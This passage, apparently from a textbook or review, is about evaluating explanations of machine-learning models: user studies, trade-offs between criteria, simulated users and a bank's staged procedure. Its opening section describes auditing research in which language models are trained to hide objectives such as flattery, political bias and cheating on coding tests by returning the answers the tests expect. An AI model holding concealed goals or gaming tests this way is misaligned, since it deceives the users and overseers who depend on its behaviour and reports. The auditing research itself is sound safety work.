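For some explanations, the real task is auditing, which means looking for unwanted behaviour in a model before people rely on it. Auditors of a real model don't know what they have missed, so researchers train a flaw into a language model, teach the model to conceal it, and see whether investigators find it. The researchers can then compare investigators who have a particular tool with investigators who don't.

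Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such an auditing game with four teams of people, three of which discovered a model's hidden objective. But four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and nobody can repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

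The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied text openings and had the model under investigation complete them outside the usual chat format, without looking at that model's internals.

Tools that do look inside a model helped less, and only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that described it, and had used the weaker of two methods to teach concealment. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations instead. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by nearly four points. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the altered models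 often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can label, pointed to the formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator achieves the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, the fraud analysts had more information but made no better use of it. The sparse autoencoder did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs.

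An AI agent is a poor substitute for a human auditor, but companies increasingly use agents for such audits, and in those audits the agent is the intended user. The planted flaws are a bigger worry, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces that may make them easier to find than flaws that developed on their own. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviour.

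### When a test finds no benefit

A test with three analysts or eight scorers can miss a large effect. In the second fraud experiment, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. The margin of error for these differences is about 16 points, so the explanations could have done serious harm, or a little good, without the experiment detecting it. More orders would narrow that margin but would not show whether analysts at another retailer would respond the same way.

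Professionals are also hard to recruit. The fraud researchers say on AIhub that the analysts had to take time from their regular work to participate. For their next project, on matching papers with reviewers, the researchers began with a simplified task and substitute participants.

The system may have changed by the time results appear. The second fraud experiment used orders from autumn 2019, but the paper came out in 2024. Developers replace language models much faster than that, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to benefit more from the same tools.

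A null result doesn't show why the explanations failed to help the fraud analysts, and this limitation is the hardest to fix by running a bigger experiment. The explanations may have been unfaithful to the model, they may have been faithful but told experienced analysts nothing new, or the analysts may have stopped reading them. Each problem would need a different remedy, and only the first is a fault of the explanation method. In interviews, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and wanted the display to direct them to the relevant information. That suggests a problem with usefulness, but analysts can't tell from an explanation whether it is faithful.

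Functional tests can help here. Jesus and colleagues counted how many of the model's 111 features each method used in its explanations. LIME used 34 and showed the same feature in 90% of orders, while TreeInterpreter used 107. This may be why the analysts found LIME less helpful for deciding quickly. An explanation that hardly changes between orders does well on continuity but gives an analyst little reason to read it. Similarly, once researchers have checked that a method is faithful, they can look for the cause of a failure in the display or the task.

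Success in the real task doesn't make functional tests unnecessary either. By the formula above, a false but persuasive explanation can raise accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. A bank's test could then show its loan officers becoming more accurate while refused applicants, who took no part in the test, received false reasons. The bank would find this out only by checking whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

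## Choosing criteria for a purpose

Nobody can test an explanation method against every criterion, and some criteria conflict, so a bank has to decide which ones matter for the people who will use its explanations. Many people who work with these methods seem unsure how to do this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 44.1% (fifteen people) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 35.3% had used computed scores and 11.8% had run a user study, while 23.5% had either skipped evaluating faithfulness or assumed the explanations were faithful. About half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Even so, about three quarters said explanations had helped them at least moderately.

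The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share behind the 44.1% could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that practitioners ignore computed scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter for their work. That may be right, but the reported answers don't establish it, since some respondents may not have known which scores exist.

### A fixed order

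The simplest guide to choosing criteria is a ranking. Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness first, because an explanation that doesn't have to be true could be anything. Consistency and continuity come next, followed by brevity and plausibility, which help people understand the explanation. Efficiency and coverage (whether the method can explain every case) come last. They offer this ranking only as general guidance and call an exact order implausible, because needs differ.

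We can test the order on a refused applicant who needs advice and an auditor who needs every detail. Suppose the bank's new model uses four of its ten available features. Explanation *P* lists two of those four. Explanation *Q* lists all four, plus two that the model ignores. F1, a common score for such lists, combines the share of listed features that the model uses with the share of used features that the list includes. *P* gets 0.67 and *Q* gets 0.80, so a bank that puts faithfulness first and measures it with F1 would give everyone *Q*.

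That suits the auditor, who loses only a little time checking two irrelevant features. The applicant would be better off with *P*, because they might otherwise spend a year improving something the model ignores. Subhash and colleagues similarly argue that a loan applicant needs a short list with no false entries, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may prefer some false entries to a missed discovery. Both the applicant and the auditor want a faithful explanation, but the order doesn't determine which kind of unfaithfulness is worse.

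Dembinsky and colleagues count contrastivity as part of plausibility, so the order also gives it a low priority, even though it matters a great deal to an applicant. An explanation can also be completely faithful without helping. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that correctly describes the model but requires a person to change their age or race.

A ranking of criteria makes more sense as a set of minimum requirements. Once an explanation is accurate enough for its purpose, the bank can choose a shorter or clearer version even if it is slightly less faithful. The letter that tells every applicant "your income was too low" would still fail the accuracy requirement.

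### Weights

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, propose letting the user set the balance. They express each property as a loss, a number that is lower when the explanation has more of the property. Their method then searches for the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(E; f)$$

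The two applicants from the max model, with ratings of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), show how this works. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the attributions of the first rating, *x*₁, for the first and second applicant. The gradients are 1 and 0. If we measure faithfulness by the squared distance from the gradients and continuity by the squared difference between the two applicants, we have to minimise

$$(E_1-1)^2 + E_2^2 + \lambda(E_1-E_2)^2$$

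Setting both derivatives to zero gives *E*₁ + *E*₂ = 1 and *E*₁ − *E*₂ = 1/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | *E*₁ | *E*₂ | Squared error | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 0.694 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.454 | 0.002 |
| Very large | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0 |

A little continuity adds almost no error here. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 removes about 30% of the squared difference and adds an error of only 0.014. Raising λ from 1 to 10 doubles the error to remove a difference that was already small.

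This gives users more control than adjusting the noise in SmoothGrad does. For *f*(*x*) = *x*³, the gradient is 3*x*², and averaging it over noise of size σ gives 3*x*² + 3σ². The noise adds the same amount to every explanation, so the explanations become less accurate but no more alike. For *f*(*x*) = *eˣ*, the noise multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which is greater than 1, so the explanations become less accurate and differ more. Tadesse and colleagues observed both failures in experiments.

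Deciding how much weight to give each criterion is harder. Tadesse and colleagues leave the weights to the user and list some evidence about what different tasks need, but that evidence supports only a ranking, such as "robustness before faithfulness", not numerical weights. Some of the evidence is also weak. They cite the heatmap experiment by Colin and colleagues as showing that smooth explanations help people detect a model's biases, but that experiment compared whole methods, so it didn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

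The effect of a weight can also depend on the number of cases explained and the units of the model's output. Suppose we explain 100 applicants instead of two, half with a gradient of 1 and half with 0, and add up the squared differences over all pairs. With λ = 1, the attributions are 0.505 and 0.495 instead of ⅔ and ⅓, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of applicants. If the model's output is in pence instead of pounds, squared losses grow by a factor of 10,000, but the complexity loss, which adds up absolute values, grows by a factor of only 100, so the same weights balance the criteria differently.

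The choice of which inputs count as similar also affects how strict a criterion is. In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues treated every pair of inputs as equally similar, so their robustness loss penalised any difference between explanations, even for inputs that were far apart. This is a much stronger requirement than continuity.

In a weighted sum, enough continuity can also outweigh any error. With a very large λ, the bank would tell both applicants that *x*₁ deserves half the credit, which is wrong for both. The bank could instead set a limit on the error, such as requiring every attribution to be within 0.1 of the gradient, and then make the explanations as similar as possible, which gives (0.9, 0.1). A weight of λ = 0.125 gives the same answer, but an error limit of 0.1 is much easier to justify to a regulator.

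### Evidence by task

A bank could also find out which properties help people with a given task. Most user studies compare methods, and their results are hard to apply elsewhere. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, found LIME best for questions about a changed input, while Hase and Bansal found prototypes better. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that neither result shows why one method helped more, and they varied the properties themselves instead.

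They wrote small formulas to serve as the models and constructed four kinds of feature attribution for them:

- accurate explanations, as faithful as possible to each case
- short explanations, with only two features
- constant explanations, the same for every case and therefore perfectly continuous
- short constant explanations

Within each restriction, they made the explanations as faithful as they could. They recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed questions about the instructions. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation, which left about ten people in each group. Participants studied ten examples with the correct answers and then answered 30 questions.

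The questions were about the health of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the auditing task, they judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement. In the what-if task, they judged whether a patient's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. In the prediction task, they predicted a diagnosis, with or without time pressure.

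| Task | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Accurate explanations beat all the others | Same result |
| What-if | Constant beat short, but not accurate | Constant beat both accurate and short |
| Prediction | Accurate beat only the short constant ones | Accurate beat both constant kinds |
| Prediction under time pressure | No significant differences | Short beat accurate |

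The auditing result is the strongest, and it supports putting faithfulness first for an auditor, but the study's design partly produced it. The model sometimes depended only slightly on the forbidden measurement, so an explanation limited to the two largest features would leave it out. One participant with short explanations noticed that the forbidden measurement scored 0 even in examples where the correct answer was that the doctor had used it. Accurate information wasn't always enough, though. Four participants compared the forbidden measurement's score with the others, although any score other than 0 meant that the doctor had used it.

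The evidence for continuity is weaker, because the constant explanations clearly beat the accurate ones only in the better-scoring half of each group, which Nofshin and colleagues selected after seeing the scores. Selecting this way makes differences look more certain than they are. For example, suppose two groups of ten don't really differ, and we keep the best five from each. All five from the first group will outscore all five from the second about 1.6% of the time, but a test that treats them as two ordinary groups of five would give a probability of 0.4%.

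The what-if result may also be about faithfulness more than continuity. The model in that task combined a steady trend with rapid waves. For one measurement it was

$$f(x) = 20x + 5\sin(20x)$$

At *x* = 0.15 the slope is −79. Raising *x* by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.8, as the slope predicts, but raising it by 1 increases the output by 15. The accurate explanations described the slope near the patient's current value, while the constant ones gave the overall trend. The trend was the better guide for the paper's sample question, because the measurement in it falls by 15 and each wave is only about 0.3 wide. The constant explanations would have misled everyone if their trend had been wrong.

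As with smoothing in the max model, an explanation for a loan applicant should match the size of the change the applicant can make.

### Simulated users

Testing every combination of properties and tasks with people would be too expensive, so Chen and colleagues proposed using simulated users to choose which explanations to test. The researcher trains a machine-learning model to do the participant's task, using exactly the information a participant would see, and measures its accuracy on new cases. If the model is much more accurate with one explanation than with another, the first explanation probably contains more of the information the task requires.

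Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if a feature increased, and detecting a systematic error in the training data. When simulated users' accuracy differed significantly between two explanations, people's accuracy did too. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences or using simulated accuracy to predict human accuracy. Their simulated users also had no cognitive biases, which is one reason the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) considers it unrealistic to replace human evaluation with simulation.

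Nofshin and colleagues made their simulated users more limited. Each was a decision tree at most two levels deep, trained on ten examples, and it received numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version used only the two largest attributions when working out a prediction, to imitate someone under time pressure. The simulated users predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven of these were significant among all participants, and 13 were significant in the better-scoring half. None was significant in the opposite direction.

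A simulated user can still make both kinds of mistake. The edge detector with the painted white square would get a perfect score with a simulated user, as it would with people. In the auditing task, people did better than the simulation because the decision tree tested for a fairly large score on the forbidden measurement, while people learned to look for any score other than 0.

Nofshin and colleagues simulated 18 combinations of task, model and user, found differences in ten, and tested four of those ten with people. They didn't test with people any of the combinations in which the simulation showed no difference, so their study can't show how often the simulation wrongly rejects a useful explanation. A bank that relies on simulated users should therefore include one or two of the rejected explanations in its human test.

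### Evaluation cards

Choosing a score is easier if its developers say what it measures and when it fails. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for every paper that introduces a score. It asks for the property the score measures, the level of evaluation, the assumptions, the evidence that the score works, and any known failures. It also asks how a method could score well without improving the property, and which score should take priority if two disagree. For max-sensitivity, part of the card might read:

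| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Continuity |
| Level of evaluation | Functional |
| Assumptions | Inputs within the chosen radius should get similar explanations |
| Gaming risk | An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score |
| Known failure | Penalises the correct gradient of the max model when the two ratings are nearly equal |
| If scores disagree | For a dispute about one decision, give priority to faithfulness |

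The entries on gaming and failure would be the most useful to a bank, since developers have little reason to advertise these problems. Developers might also fill in those entries badly for that reason. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that reviewers, starting at workshops, check whether the important fields contain enough detail. They would let a language model draft the factual entries but leave the judgements to the authors.

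Gipiškis and Kurasova's example card describes the area under the deletion curve and calls a high score good, although in the usual version of that score a smaller area means a better explanation. The form has no field for which direction is better, though one would be easy to add, so a reader could rank the methods in reverse. Readers also can't tell from a card which property their purpose requires, and Gipiškis and Kurasova deliberately don't prescribe any.

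### When a score can replace a test with people

A computed score can stand in for a human test once researchers have shown that it predicts people's performance on the same task, with the same kind of user. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this task-grounded objective evaluation, and see such scores as a cheaper complement to human tests, not a complete replacement. For example, researchers would test the hypothesis that continuity helps loan officers, and rely on the continuity score only if the hypothesis holds.

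One small study is not enough to demonstrate a link between a score and usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared six methods in each scenario, and with six methods a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Recruiting more participants would make each method's result more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only six points.

A better experiment would change one property in small steps. For example, a bank could produce explanations with ten different values of λ and measure how well people do with each. The results would also provide a basis for choosing the weights, at least for that task.

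Even a well-established link may not extend to other users. Nofshin and colleagues found that far fewer of the simulated predictions held for all participants than for the better-scoring half, so a score that works for skilled analysts could fail for applicants. The link may also stop holding when developers optimize for the score, because they can produce explanations unlike any in the original experiment.

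Some questions about an explanation can be answered without a user study. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would be enough, it can check this by changing the income and running the model again. The bank does need a user study to find out whether applicants understand the advice and can follow it.

### A staged procedure

These approaches work better together than alone. A bank could proceed as follows:

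1. Name the users, the decision they have to make, and the error that would harm them most.
2. Set a minimum standard of faithfulness for the question those users are asking, and reject methods that fail it. Include dummy explanations to check that the score can detect a fake.
3. Choose the other properties the task requires, and check whether they conflict for this model, as the impossibility proofs show they can.
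4. Use simulated users to narrow the remaining choices.
5. Test the best candidates with people on a simplified task, alongside the model's output alone and a placebo explanation.
6. Test the winner with the intended users in their real work.
7. Publish the scores with their cards, and repeat the relevant tests when the model, the display or the users change.

The bank's two users would lead it to different choices:

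| | Refused applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What change would get me the loan? | Does postcode affect decisions? |
| Worst error | Advice that doesn't work | A factor left out |
| Test without people | Make the change and rerun the model | Change only the postcode, rerun the model and compare the result with the explanation |
| Other needs | A short answer, and advice that will still work after retraining | Every feature, however small its effect |
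| Can give up | A full account of the score | Brevity |
| Test with people | Can applicants understand and follow the advice? | Do auditors notice a small entry in a long list? |

Each stage of the procedure can eliminate the best method by mistake. If three stages each have a 90% chance of keeping it, and their mistakes are independent, it survives all three only 73% of the time. When a small study tests many candidates, the winner may just have been lucky, so the real-task test should use new participants and new cases.

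The minimum standard in the second step is also partly arbitrary. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few scores have an agreed threshold for a good explanation, so they recommend comparing explanations with random or very simple ones. An explanation can easily beat a random one and still be too inaccurate for an applicant to rely on.

A small lender may be unable to afford the later stages, and tests with a few professionals can miss large effects anyway. Such a lender can reasonably fall back on the fixed order. Dembinsky and colleagues consider faithfulness the most important property when in doubt, and brevity often the most practical. The lender should then claim only that its explanations are accurate and short, since it has no evidence that they help anyone.

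The first step may be the weakest, because the bank chooses the purpose. If the bank defines success as fewer complaints, an explanation that mentions low income but omits the postcode penalty might do very well in tests with applicants. The faithfulness test would reveal the omission only if the bank had listed the postcode among the things applicants are entitled to know. Applicants, or a regulator acting for them, should therefore help choose the purpose.
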